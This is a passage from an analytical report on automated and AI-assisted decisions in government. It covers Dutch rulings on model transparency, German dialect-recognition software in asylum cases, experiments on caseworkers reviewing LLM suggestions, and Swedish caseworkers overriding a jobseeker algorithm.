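*Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (Benhadi, 2019) describes one such case, about a ring road in Groningen. The government had used a computer model to calculate the traffic noise. At the hearing, the minister admitted that an acoustics expert could not check the calculation from the published maps and data, because the model's coordinates were missing. The minister argued that the files were too large to attach and that opponents could have made an appointment to see them. In 2015 the court rejected this argument, ruling that the minister should have supplied the data without being asked, in digital form if necessary, or at least have stated where people could inspect them.

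### The AERIUS ruling

The same court, the judicial division of the Council of State (Raad van State), went further in *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017). The case concerned AERIUS, software that calculates how much nitrogen a farm, road or other project will deposit on protected nature areas. Authorities had to use it to decide whether a project needed a permit and whether there was room for its emissions. AERIUS is a conventional calculation model, not a machine-learning system, but few people affected by its results could have checked them.

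A conservation group had challenged permits for six livestock farms near the Peel, an area of raised bog. It complained that outsiders could hardly find out which assumptions and calculations lay behind the results. The court agreed that in partly automated decisions like these, the system could be a "black box" to the people affected. They would then be at a disadvantage in court because they could not check how the authority had reached its decision.

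The court therefore required the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the system fully, in good time and on their own initiative. People had to be able to assess this material, or have someone assess it for them, and to dispute it with reasons. The option of having someone else assess it matters for people who lack the expertise themselves. For example, a conservation volunteer who cannot model ammonia can take the published material to someone who can.

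The government had already published 190 factsheets about AERIUS, but Benhadi lists ten gaps that the court still found. For instance, the factsheets did not describe how the system allowed for farmers moving animals to farms near the Peel. The calculations behind the threshold for needing a permit were missing, and nobody had shown where the assumed percentages of farms going out of business came from. An official who saw 190 factsheets might easily have assumed that they covered these points.

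One of the group's objections shows how non-specialists can use a complicated model's track record to challenge it. According to the calculations, nitrogen emissions had fallen between 2000 and 2012, but measurements showed that the concentration of ammonia in the air had not fallen since 2000. A non-specialist can see that this difference needs explaining, even without the expertise to explain it. The court found it unclear how the forecast had taken the measurements into account.

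Publishing the same material would reveal less about an LLM. Its developers did not write a rule for each answer, so no list of assumptions fully explains why it gave a particular one. An agency could still publish the instructions it gave the model, the documents the model searched and the results of tests on the agency's own cases. An outside specialist could use these to look for weaknesses.

### When officials defer to medical reports

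A right to reject expert advice may make little difference in practice. In the UK's Work Capability Assessment, which tests how far illness or disability limits a person's ability to work, a contractor's health professional assessed the claimant and a civil servant then decided the claim. Malcolm Harrington, a professor of occupational medicine, reviewed the system for the government in 2010. He found that decision-makers rarely departed from the contractor's advice, and he wanted them to have a more central role.

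These assessors were human, so AI is not the only reason that officials defer. An official who rejects a medical report has to justify a conclusion on a subject in which the assessor is qualified and they are not. Accepting the report is easier to defend, even if the official has doubts.

It is also hard to tell from the outside whether the official is right to defer. If nearly all the reports are correct, a competent official should nearly always follow them, but so will one who never reads them. To tell the two apart, an agency would have to know which reports were wrong and check whether the official followed those.

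### A language the official does not speak

German asylum officials can face an even wider expertise gap. Many applicants have no valid identity documents, so the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) looks for other evidence of where they come from. Since 2017 it has used software that estimates an applicant's language or dialect from a recording of their speech. An official who does not speak Arabic cannot judge from the recording whether the result is plausible.

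The Sussex Centre for Migration Research links the introduction of the software partly to the case of Franco A., a German far-right extremist who pretended to be Syrian and received subsidiary protection. This status is for people who do not qualify as refugees but would face serious harm if they returned home. The case helps explain why the office wanted a check that did not depend on an official's impression. Staff had used the software almost 10,000 times by April 2018, according to a paper from the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament.

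The kinds of evidence Goldman describes give the official little help here. The official could not judge most of an explanation of the software's result. For example, if the explanation were based on how an applicant pronounced a certain consonant, the official would not know whether people in Damascus pronounce it that way. An interpreter might know, and could give an independent second opinion if they had not already seen the software's result.

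AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software* quotes the computational linguist Mark Liberman, who is sceptical about training a machine to classify spoken Farsi, Dari and Pashto, although he stresses that he is no expert on Persian languages. Liberman directs the consortium that supplies most of the software's training data, so he knows the material well and has no obvious interest in criticising the project.

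The technology did have a track record, but on a different task. When BAMF announced its trials, Biometric Update's *Germany to use voice recognition software to analyze refugees’ dialects* reported that the software used the same voice authentication technology as banks and insurance companies. Success at confirming that a caller is the customer whose voice a bank has on file is weak evidence that the technology can identify where a stranger comes from, which is what BAMF wants to know.

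The published evidence on dialects is less encouraging. In questions published in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 19/1663*, members of parliament cited a 2016 study in which they said the software assigned recordings to one of the four most widely spoken Arabic dialects with an accuracy of only 60%. That is better than the 25% expected from guessing evenly among four dialects, but the software was still wrong in two cases out of five. Later versions may do better.

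Even a perfect dialect classifier could not establish an applicant's nationality. The software distinguishes four Arabic dialects (Egyptian, Iraqi, Levantine and Gulf), according to FragDenStaat's *BAMF's use of Language and Dialect Identification Assistance System (DIAS)*, a request for information from a research project on asylum. People speak Levantine Arabic in Syria, Lebanon and Jordan, among other places, so a correct result of "Levantine" cannot distinguish a Syrian from a Jordanian who claims to be Syrian. A Syrian who grew up near Iraq may also speak more like an Iraqi.

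The researchers also asked BAMF where the training data came from and which other languages the software now covered. They should not have had to ask under the standard in the AERIUS ruling, though that ruling does not bind German authorities. BAMF's *Tutorial DIAS 3.1* (2022) shows staff how to sign in, enter the applicant's file number and start the analysis. But an official can follow these steps correctly and still not know how much weight to give the result.

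BAMF was still using the software in June 2026, when Verfassungsblog (2026), a site on constitutional law, warned of its dangers for individual rights. The site also noted that people often describe the software as neutral and objective, while information about such systems has become harder to obtain. *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (Mrkaja, 2025) had already called the office's digital tools expensive, error-prone and seldom helpful.

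### How often is a flag correct?

Suppose that the software is much better than the 2016 study suggests, and is right 85% of the time for honest and dishonest applicants alike. Suppose also, purely for the sake of the example, that 5% of applicants misstate their origin. Out of 2,000 applicants, 100 would misstate their origin and 1,900 would tell the truth.

| | Misstate their origin | Tell the truth | Total |
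|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 | 285 | 370 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 1,615 | 1,630 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

The software flags 370 people, and 85 of them have misstated their origin, so a flag is correct about 23% of the time. Most of the people flagged are honest, as in the earlier example of fraud flags.

Dialect software might catch more than the 85% of false claims assumed in the example, because it does not have to recognise a Moroccan dialect to cast doubt on a Moroccan's claim to be Syrian. Any result that does not fit Syria is enough. But this makes little difference, because even if the software caught all 100 false claims, it would still flag 285 honest applicants, and only 26% of its flags would be correct.

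The share of applicants who misstate their origin matters much more. If it were 20% instead of 5%, about 59% of the same software's flags would be correct. If it were 1%, about 5% of flags would be correct. With 85% accuracy, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than 15% of applicants misstate their origin. An official cannot learn that share from the software, and BAMF would find it hard to estimate the share because it often has no other proof of where people come from.

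On these assumptions, the chance that an applicant has misstated their origin rises from 5% to 23% once the flag is raised. That is a good reason to ask more questions about the applicant's home town, but not enough to reject the claim.

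## Can caseworkers tell when an AI answer is wrong?

Gosciak and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles to test whether they notice when an AI answer is wrong. The caseworkers had about four years of experience on average, and roughly four in five knew CalFresh, California's version of SNAP, at least moderately well.

### How the experiment worked

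Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about imaginary clients, each with four or five possible answers, only one of them correct. A short profile gave the client's age, gender, citizenship, disability and employment.

The questions came from a set of 770 about common agency errors, such as ignoring income that the client had reported. The researchers identified these errors in national SNAP quality control data from 2017 to 2022 and used the LLM GPT-4 to write questions about them. One of the examples they gave the model asks whether a full-time college student who cares for a three-year-old can count as a member of the household. (The student can, because the usual restriction on students does not apply to those caring for a child under six.) SNAP quality control experts revised the questions, and at least two experts verified each correct answer. The experiment used 89 of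 the questions, in four overlapping sets.

The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with every question. Between 0 and 21 of a caseworker's 45 suggestions were wrong, so accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%. Two older LLMs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, wrote all the suggestions, including the wrong ones. With help from SNAP experts, the researchers picked the most helpful right suggestion for each question and the most plausible wrong one, if the models had produced any. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but this matters less here than in most studies because the researchers set the accuracy themselves.

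The suggestions did not quote or cite the policy behind them, so caseworkers had to judge each one from its wording and their own knowledge.

### Better suggestions helped, up to a point

| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | – | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 63% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 87% | 73% |
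| 96–100% | 51 | 98% | 76% |

Every group that saw the chatbot's suggestions was more accurate than the caseworkers who worked alone, and the best suggestions raised accuracy by 27 percentage points. But every group would have scored higher by copying every suggestion, even the group where more than a third of them were wrong.

As the average accuracy of the chatbot's suggestions rose from 87% to 98%, the caseworkers' accuracy rose by only three points, widening the gap between them. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and find that it starts when the chatbot is about 80% accurate. The exact starting point is uncertain because only five to eight caseworkers saw each of the less accurate versions. The plateau was most pronounced on medium and hard questions. On hard questions, caseworkers were only about 65% accurate even when every suggestion was right, though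 this was up from 22% without suggestions.

The experiment doesn't show that agencies should take caseworkers out of the process, because the profile and the question contained all the facts. In a real case, caseworkers might know more about the client. Real chatbots are also less accurate than the best suggestions in the experiment. The researchers put the same 89 questions to the chatbot built by Nava Labs, the philanthropically funded division of the company Nava PBC. It answered 85% correctly when the questions were multiple-choice but only 76% when they were open-ended, often because it focused on minor points and didn't answer the question.

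### What a wrong suggestion does

The averages don't show the effect of a single wrong suggestion. To measure it, the researchers compared answers to the 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion. They classed each question as easy, medium or hard by how well the unaided caseworkers had done on it.

| | Easy (4 questions) | Medium (11) | Hard (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 75.0% | 53.9% | 22.4% |
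| Right suggestion | 85.4% | 79.1% | 67.7% |
| Wrong suggestion | 29.7% | 22.2% | 13.2% |

Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, from 75% to 30%. (Gosciak and colleagues describe this as a fall of about two-thirds, but these figures give 60%.) Most caseworkers who would have answered correctly on their own therefore got the question wrong after reading the suggestion. They probably knew enough to spot the mistake, since similar colleagues usually answered correctly without help. The suggestion seems to have made them doubt what they knew, or stopped them from thinking about it.

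On hard questions, a wrong suggestion lowered caseworkers' accuracy by only nine percentage points. Their accuracy had little room to fall, because 22% is about what someone would get by guessing among four or five answers.

For four questions in each set, the right answer depended on details in the client's profile, as in the earlier case of the 68-year-old with the missing medical deduction. Caseworkers got 33% of these questions right alone, 68% with a correct suggestion and 7% with an incorrect one. Four questions are too few for precise estimates, but the result fits what made that case difficult. A suggestion may state a real rule correctly, and the caseworker has to notice that the rule does not apply to this client.

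### Could the caseworkers judge the chatbot?

After the test, the caseworkers estimated what share of the suggestions had been correct. Their average estimate was 76%, but individual estimates were almost unrelated to the chatbot's actual accuracy (the correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Someone whose chatbot had been wrong 21 times could easily rate it as highly as someone whose chatbot had made no mistakes.

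The caseworkers said they had used about 70% of the chatbot's suggestions. How often they agreed with it did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots, or between the beginning and end of the test. Their past agreement was a better predictor of whether they would accept the next suggestion. Each additional percentage point of past agreement went with a 0.7-point higher chance of agreeing again. Some people tended to accept suggestions and others to reject them, largely regardless of quality.

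Experience barely predicted performance. Among caseworkers who saw suggestions, each additional year of experience was associated with a score about 0.4 points lower, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Self-assessment was no more useful. In one analysis that controlled for other characteristics, people who said they knew CalFresh "very well" scored 12 points lower than those who said "slightly well". That analysis used 60 variables for 114 people, and the difference was not statistically significant among those who had passed an attention check. The result is therefore no reason to think that knowledge lowers scores, but it also doesn't support choosing reviewers by how confident they feel.

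Believing that the chatbot was accurate predicted a high score better than any other characteristic. This belief was unrelated to the chatbot's actual accuracy, so it was not a sign of good judgement. Even the least accurate chatbot, at 53%, was slightly more accurate than the average unaided caseworker, so trusting any of them tended to raise scores. If a system were less accurate than the staff, the same trusting people would probably do worst.

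### Were they paying attention?

Caseworkers took a median of 37 seconds per question with the chatbot's suggestions and 38 without, so the chatbot saved almost no time. Since the 37 seconds included reading the suggestion, caseworkers evidently did not spend much extra time checking it. They also reported slightly less mental effort with suggestions, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

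Carelessness may have added some noise to the results, but it does not explain why people followed wrong suggestions. Halfway through the test, an attention check told participants to select a particular wrong answer, and 37% failed to do so. The 79 people who passed scored about the same as the whole group, at 50% alone and 77% with the best suggestions. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy from 79% to 24%, a larger drop than in the whole group.

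The study has other, more important limits. The clients were imaginary, so nobody lost benefits because of a wrong answer, and the caseworkers did not have to write their own prompts. The questions were deliberately difficult, and participants said only about half resembled situations they met in their daily work. The study covered one programme in one state, under rules that have since begun to change. Because the researchers chose the most helpful right suggestions and the most plausible wrong ones, the experiment may exaggerate both how much right suggestions help and how much wrong ones harm.

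### How accurate must the AI be before it helps?

A chatbot that is wrong often enough will do more harm than good. Gosciak and colleagues do not calculate where that point lies, but their figures make it possible to estimate it. Suppose that a share *p* of the suggestions are right. Let *U* be the caseworkers' accuracy when unaided, *R* their accuracy with a right suggestion and *W* their accuracy with a wrong one. Their overall accuracy with the chatbot is then:

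*p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × *W*

The chatbot starts to help when this exceeds *U*, so the break-even point is:

*p* = (*U* − *W*) ÷ (*R* − *W*)

The break-even point for easy questions is (75.0 − 29.7) ÷ (85.4 − 29.7), or about 81%. The same calculation gives 56% for medium questions and 17% for hard ones. Among the caseworkers who passed the attention check, the break-even points are 86%, 55% and 16%.

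A chatbot that is wrong four times out of five could still slightly improve caseworkers' answers to hard questions, but one that is right three times out of four would make their answers to easy questions worse.

These estimates are rough, especially for easy questions, of which there were only four. The researchers also classed the questions using the unaided caseworkers' answers, and on average only about 16 of those caseworkers saw each question, so some questions will have counted as easy partly because the people who saw them happened to do well. The true unaided accuracy is therefore probably a little below 75% on easy questions and a little above 22% on hard ones, which would bring the break-even points somewhat closer together.

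The calculation also assumes that a chatbot's overall accuracy doesn't change how people respond to a right or wrong suggestion. That held in the experiment, but staff who use a system for months and hear about its mistakes might become more careful. And the calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If wrongly telling a family that it does not qualify does more harm than encouraging an ineligible family to apply, an agency should estimate the two kinds of mistake separately.

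Finally, an agency has to compare each break-even point with the AI's accuracy on questions of that difficulty. Nava's chatbot got 76% of the open-ended questions right, which is below the break-even point for easy questions. But it may well do better on easy questions, as people do. Only four of the 35 questions with wrong suggestions were easy, although easy questions made up about a third of the test.

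SNAP experts had labelled the questions by difficulty in advance, but about half of the labels changed once the researchers saw how the caseworkers had answered. An agency that asks its specialists which questions its caseworkers find easy may therefore get unreliable answers.

### Why AI helps most where staff can check least

The break-even points are close to the caseworkers' unaided accuracy, which was 75% on easy questions, 54% on medium ones and 22% on hard ones. One would expect this if the caseworkers could not tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

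A caseworker could copy the AI's suggestion on a random 55% of questions and answer the rest as they would alone. On easy questions with a wrong suggestion, this caseworker would be right only when they answered alone, and then 75% of the time. They would therefore get about 34% of these questions right (45% × 75%).

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestion: experiment | 85% | 79% | 68% |
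| Right suggestion: coin | 89% | 79% | 65% |
| Wrong suggestion: experiment | 30% | 22% | 13% |
| Wrong suggestion: coin | 34% | 24% | 10% |

The coin comes within about four points of every result, so as a group the caseworkers did little better than the coin at telling good suggestions from bad. If they had been good at spotting mistakes, they would have accepted clearly more of the right suggestions and rejected clearly more of the wrong ones than the coin did. These are group averages, so they don't show that any individual chose at random. Some caseworkers probably followed nearly every suggestion and others very few.

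For the coin-tosser, the average gain from using the chatbot is 55% of the difference between the chatbot's accuracy and their own. The less a caseworker knows about a question, the larger this difference and the more the chatbot helps, but the less reliably the caseworker can check its answer.

If an update lowered a chatbot's accuracy on hard questions from 85% to 60%, caseworkers' accuracy would fall from about 60% to 46%, based on the experiment's figures. They would still answer twice as many questions correctly as they would alone, and they might not notice the change, given how poorly they judged the chatbot's accuracy. Someone who already knows the right answers would have to test the chatbot to detect the drop.

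Gosciak and colleagues think that, as chatbots improve, people ignoring correct suggestions will be a much larger problem than people following wrong ones. Their figures support this for hard questions. If 85 out of 100 suggestions were correct, caseworkers would still get about 27 of those 85 questions wrong. The 15 wrong suggestions would make them miss only one or two questions that they would have got right alone. On easy questions the difference is smaller, with about 12 errors despite correct suggestions and about 7 caused by wrong ones.

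Telling staff to trust the chatbot more would not help them tell right suggestions from wrong ones. They would accept more of both, which is worthwhile only if the chatbot is more accurate than they are on the questions at hand. The researchers suggest showing staff the chatbot's overall accuracy or quoting the policy behind each answer, though they had not yet tested whether either makes caseworkers more accurate.

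They also suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot for the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility. This makes sense if the caseworker can look up the rule or ask a specialist. But if the caseworker would otherwise rely on their own best guess on a hard question, a ban would probably lead to more wrong answers.

### Experienced adjudicators in Colorado

The Los Angeles caseworkers were often at or beyond the limits of their knowledge. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied eight unemployment insurance adjudicators in Colorado who were working within their own field.

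The tool in this trial helped adjudicators write the follow-up questions they send when a claimant and an employer give incomplete or conflicting accounts. It did not decide who was eligible. One LLM suggested topics, such as an accusation that the worker had fallen asleep on a night shift. A second turned the chosen topics into draft questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to. Both were small models that the state could run in its own secure system. The team had trained the second on questions written by some of the state's most experienced adjudicators.

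Each adjudicator worked on old claims from people who had quit their jobs, using the tool in some weeks and not in others. The adjudicators produced 788 drafts. Six people from the state's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing whether a person, the AI or both had written them.

All eight adjudicators called the tool useful. Six said they would use it regularly if they had it, and the other two said sometimes. But the tool saved an average of only four seconds per draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It sped up work on some simple claims, but on complex ones the adjudicators used the time they had gained to edit. The number of questions per draft rose from 3.8 to 4.3, but the quality did not clearly improve.

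| Drafts compared | Comparisons | What the reviewers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with AI, or adjudicator alone | 750 | No clear preference |
| AI alone, or the questions originally sent | 90 | AI 54%, original 31%, equal 14% |
| Adjudicator alone, or the questions originally sent | 105 | Adjudicator in the trial 56%, original 26% |
| Adjudicator with AI, or AI alone | 202 | Adjudicator with AI, strongly |

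The AI looks clearly better than normal practice in the second row, but with only 90 comparisons the result could still be due to chance. It would be a mistake to credit the AI with any improvement on the old drafts, because adjudicators in the trial beat the original questions by an even wider margin without any AI (third row).

Magesh and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The eight adjudicators, whom the state had not chosen at random, may have been more expert than their average colleague. They had no backlog and saw all the relevant information in one place. And they may have taken more care because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect). The trial cannot separate these explanations. An agency that introduced such a tool and compared the new drafts only with last year's could easily conclude that the AI had improved them.

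The researchers argue that the model could help when claims surge and the state has to hire many new staff, because it performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions. That is plausible, but nobody in the trial was new to the job or working under the pressure of a surge.

The last row of the table is the most encouraging evidence for human review. The adjudicators sent only 22% of the AI's drafts unchanged and almost never discarded one entirely, and their edits improved the drafts. Magesh and colleagues conclude that there is little sign that adjudicators relied on the AI too much or too little.

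This does not contradict the Los Angeles results, because the adjudicators had a different task and knew more about it. They could read the whole claim and had long experience writing such questions. But the trial contained no planted mistakes, so it can't show how many bad questions or missing topics the adjudicators overlooked. The reviewers judged which of two drafts was better, and the better draft could still have omitted something important. A poor follow-up question is also easier to correct than a wrong answer about eligibility, since the adjudicator can write to the claimant again.

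The two adjudicators who said the tool often helped them find topics they would otherwise have missed did benefit from it. They asked roughly one more question per draft with it, and the reviewers strongly preferred their AI-assisted drafts to their unaided ones. Their unaided drafts had been noticeably worse than their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when they used the tool.

Magesh and colleagues think this suggests that such tools could make decisions more consistent and help less experienced staff. The pattern fits the Los Angeles finding that AI helps most where people do worst alone. But it rests on two people, whom the researchers grouped by their survey answers and not by experience. The survey may also show how well people judge whether a tool improves their own work. Everyone called the tool useful, including those whose work it did not improve, but only the two people it helped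 said it had found topics they had missed. With so few people this may be a coincidence, but an agency could ask staff the more specific question at no cost.

### The Los Angeles pilot

In the experiment, a suggestion appeared with every question, whether or not the caseworker wanted one. In Nava's 14-week pilot in Los Angeles County, 61 caseworkers at six organisations could choose whether to use the company's chatbot. Unlike the suggestions in the experiment, the chatbot's answers included sources.

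Chen and colleagues report both the pilot and a randomised trial of 125 caseworkers. The trial appears to be the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, since it has the same number of participants and the two reports share five authors, so it should not count as a second piece of evidence. The pilot is not fully independent of the experiment either, because 41 of the 125 caseworkers took part in both.

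The headline result is that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%. *Helping the Helpers*, Digital Government Hub's short guide to the evaluation, presents this as a finding of the trial and the pilot together, but it appears to come from the trial alone. In the trial, suggestions raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points from a base of 49%, a relative gain of a little over 40%. If that is the source, the figure measures how much caseworkers improved on test questions when given suggestions that experts had selected, not how much better they advised real clients.

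The pilot provides more evidence about whether people use such a tool. About 65% of the caseworkers with access used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week. Use declined over time and was higher at sites that took an active part in training. Forty per cent of respondents were willing enough to recommend the chatbot to count as "promoters", but the overall satisfaction score was only 11. That score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of unhappy users, so almost 30% must have been unhappy with it. There were some signs that the chatbot reduced the burden of learning the rules, but the sample was too small to be sure.

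Whether caseworkers use an AI chatbot depends partly on how much they think they already know. Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) reports that some used it to double-check steps and required documents before advising a client. One used it to learn about tax credits for foster youth before holding advice sessions on those credits. Others did not open it because they felt they already knew the answer, preferred the official websites or worried that its rules were out of date.

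In the experiment, the chatbot helped most on hard questions and could do serious harm on easy ones, so consulting it only when unsure is a sensible policy. But this works only for caseworkers who recognise when they might be wrong. Those who feel certain of a wrong answer have no reason to consult the chatbot, and unaided caseworkers were wrong a quarter of the time even on the easy questions where the researchers measured the effect of wrong suggestions.

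## Do decisions improve when staff depart from the system's recommendation?

Staff can have good reasons to disagree with a system in real cases, unlike in the Los Angeles test questions. A caseworker may know a fact that the system lacks, or may care about something its developers left out, such as how much a training course would help.

An override can also make a decision worse. Staff may misjudge the case, treat similar people differently or act on a prejudice. Even well-meant overrides do harm if staff make them in the wrong cases, so staff have to be selective.

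Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 800 right, and a caseworker overrides 100 of the answers. If the caseworker picked those 100 at random, about 20 overrides would correct a mistake and 80 would replace a right answer with a wrong one, leaving 740 right. To keep the total at 800, 50 of the overrides have to correct mistakes, two and a half times as many as random picks would. If the system gets 950 right, the 100 overrides have to include all 50 of its mistakes to keep the total at 950. The more accurate the system, the fewer overrides staff can make before decisions get worse, unless one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

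A high override rate doesn't by itself show whether overrides improve decisions. Social workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, disagreed with a child welfare tool's risk scores about a third of the time, according to university research obtained by the Associated Press. Whether that helped children depends on how often the scores were wrong in those cases.

### Jobseekers in Sweden

*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) is the most detailed test of overrides. It examined about 130,000 decisions by 892 caseworkers at the Swedish Public Employment Service about people who became unemployed in 2022. For each person, the caseworker chose between independent job search and a programme, such as job coaching or vocational training.

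An algorithm first used 26 pieces of information about each jobseeker, including age, education, past unemployment and postcode, to predict whether they would find work within six months without help. It then recommended programmes for those with the poorest prospects. Caseworkers saw the recommendation but not the score behind it.

By the service's own count, the algorithm classified only 68% of outcomes correctly, against 57% for random classification. It relied heavily on facts about the jobseeker's neighbourhood because the service had little data on individuals. It also learned from unreliable outcome data. Staff who checked case files by hand found a new job or course that the service's register had missed in 20–25% of them. A caseworker who talked to the jobseeker would seem to have a good chance of doing better.

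Caseworkers are usually difficult to compare because some get harder cases. In Sweden, however, jobseekers booked remote meetings without knowing whom they would meet, and the service spread the bookings among caseworkers across the country, which made assignment close to random. Jobseekers' characteristics were almost unrelated to how often their caseworker overrode the algorithm, so differences in outcomes probably came from the caseworkers' decisions.

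Caseworkers overrode 13.5% of the recommendations. They overrode about 9% of those for independent search and 54% of those for a programme. Many decisions were not recorded directly, so Rambjer inferred them from whether the person started a programme within three months. Some apparent overrides may therefore be cases where the person never took up their place.

### What the needs-based measure means

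Rambjer measures how closely decisions follow need by the share of people sent to search alone who find a full-time job within six months. Suppose two caseworkers each see 100 similar jobseekers and send 87 of them to look for work alone. If 52 of the first caseworker's 87 find such a job, and only 48 of the second's do, the first was better at picking out people who could manage without help and at saving the programmes for people who needed them.

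Comparing the caseworkers with the algorithm is fair only if both send the same share of jobseekers to search alone, because whichever sends fewer can keep to the strongest candidates and should see a higher percentage of them find work. The caseworkers sent 87% of jobseekers to search alone and the algorithm would have sent 91%, so the caseworkers should have had the higher rate. Without adjusting for this difference, the rates are almost equal, at 56.5% for the caseworkers and an estimated 56.6% for the algorithm.

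There is also a gap in the data. If the algorithm recommended independent search and the caseworker chose a programme, nobody can observe how the person would have fared alone. Rambjer fills the gap using the differences between caseworkers, who sent anywhere from 71% to 97% of their jobseekers to search alone. The method works in three steps:

1. Take only the jobseekers whose scores are above a certain cutoff.
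2. For each caseworker, plot the share of these people who searched alone against the employment rate among them.
3. Draw a line through the points and extend it to 100%.

The end of the line is an estimate of what would have happened if everyone above the cutoff had searched alone, as an algorithm with that cutoff would have recommended. Repeating this for many cutoffs gives a figure to compare with each caseworker's own.

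| Who chose the people to search alone | Their employment rate, compared with a random choice |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 0.5 percentage points higher |
| The algorithm, with the service's cutoffs | 1.8 points higher |
| The algorithm's original ranking | 2.8 points higher |

Caseworkers' rate was half a percentage point above chance and 1.3 points below the algorithm's. (These figures follow the paper's table; one sentence in the text has them half a point below chance.) While 71% of caseworkers beat a random choice, 20% outperformed the algorithm. The overrides erased more than two-thirds of the algorithm's gain over chance.

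This result depends on extending the line correctly. A more cautious method, which assumes the best or worst outcome for everyone whose result is missing, gave a range too wide to be very useful. The sample also leaves out people under 25 and those who went to a local office, for example because they needed an interpreter. Staff might learn more about some of them from a conversation than from a register.

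Overrides did not raise total employment either. Compared with no overrides, the average override rate was associated with a 1.4-percentage-point lower probability of full-time work within six months. By 12 months the difference was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

### Different aims or poor predictions?

A caseworker can score badly on the needs-based measure even if their predictions are accurate. Suppose one jobseeker has a 20% chance of finding work alone and a 25% chance after a course. Another has a 50% chance alone and a 70% chance after the course. The first needs help more, but the second gains four times as much from the course. The Swedish algorithm estimates only how people would do alone, so it would put the first jobseeker ahead. A caseworker who wanted to get as many people as possible into work would choose the second.

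The Swedish government wants the service both to help those at most risk and to raise employment. *Prediction versus discretion*, a short project description by Fredriksson and Rambjer, notes that caseworkers may pursue either aim and may also use information that the algorithm lacks.

Caseworkers had to record their reasons whenever they turned down a recommendation for job search assistance, which is mainly coaching, and some of these explanations are still available. Rambjer compared the later employment rate of people sent to search alone with the 55.6% expected if the caseworkers had chosen at random.

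| Recorded reason | Jobseekers | Employment rate, compared with a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Has some work already, or a job starting soon | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
| Has good prospects, in the caseworker's view | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Already gets help from a body funded by employers and unions | 295 | 16.5 points lower |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
| Declined the programme | 195 | 32.0 points lower |

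The second row is the best evidence that caseworkers can predict who will find work. When they wrote that someone had good prospects, that person was more likely than average to find work. The comparison is imperfect because most of these people had been unemployed for six months or more, and having to give a reason may have made the caseworkers more careful. But caseworkers who predicted no better than chance would be unlikely to get this result.

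The lower rows show how a caseworker can score poorly on the needs-based measure while doing the job properly. People who sit on a company's board or already get help from one of these bodies are normally ineligible for the programmes, but the algorithm had no data on either condition. When a caseworker applied the rule to someone with poor prospects, that person was left to search alone and the caseworker's score fell. When a jobseeker declined a programme, the caseworker could have insisted, but the service also tells staff to take people's wishes into account.

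The service itself gave up some accuracy for another aim. In September 2022 it began raising the cutoff for people who had been unemployed longer, which moved help towards them and away from newly unemployed people at high risk. Its cutoffs lowered the result on the needs-based measure by a full point, nearly as much as the caseworkers' overrides did.

So human error does not fully explain the 1.3 points. But caseworkers recorded reasons for only a minority of the overrides. About 60% moved people from independent search to a programme, and caseworkers did not have to explain those. If they were choosing the people who would benefit most, employment should have risen, but within six months it fell. Rambjer suggests that caseworkers may have tried to prioritise benefit over need and misjudged who would benefit. Some courses may also take more than a year to improve employment, which the data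 could not show.

The successful 20% of caseworkers had about the same pay and experience as their colleagues but overrode the algorithm slightly less often, in 12.2% of cases against 13.9%. More of their jobseekers found work, but this is partly true by definition, because these caseworkers were chosen based on the employment of their jobseekers who searched alone.

Caseworkers overrode the algorithm most often in borderline cases. Just below the cutoff for independent search, they rejected about 70% of the recommendations for a programme. People just above and just below the cutoff were about equally likely to end up searching independently, so the recommendation seems to have made almost no difference in these cases. Overrides do the least harm here, since nearly equal scores give little basis for treating two people differently.

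These findings concern an algorithm that the service replaced in April 2023. The new algorithm is more accurate and lists the main factors behind each prediction. Caseworkers may now override it in any direction without approval.

### Immigrants and people born in Sweden

The caseworkers did correct one imbalance. The table shows the share of each group that the algorithm recommended for a programme and the share that caseworkers sent to one.

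| | Born in Sweden | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's recommendation | 6.6% | 16.1% |
| Caseworkers' decision | 12.7% | 15.3% |

Immigrants had poorer job prospects on average, which justifies part of the gap between them and Swedish-born jobseekers in the algorithm's recommendations. Rambjer finds that about seven percentage points remain after allowing for this, and treats them as a bias in immigrants' favour. Caseworkers closed most of the gap, almost entirely by sending nearly twice as many Swedish-born jobseekers to programmes as the algorithm recommended.

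At the average override rate, staff overrides seem to have lowered Swedish-born jobseekers' chance of full-time work within six months by about 1.6 percentage points. The study found no clear effect for immigrants, though that estimate is imprecise.

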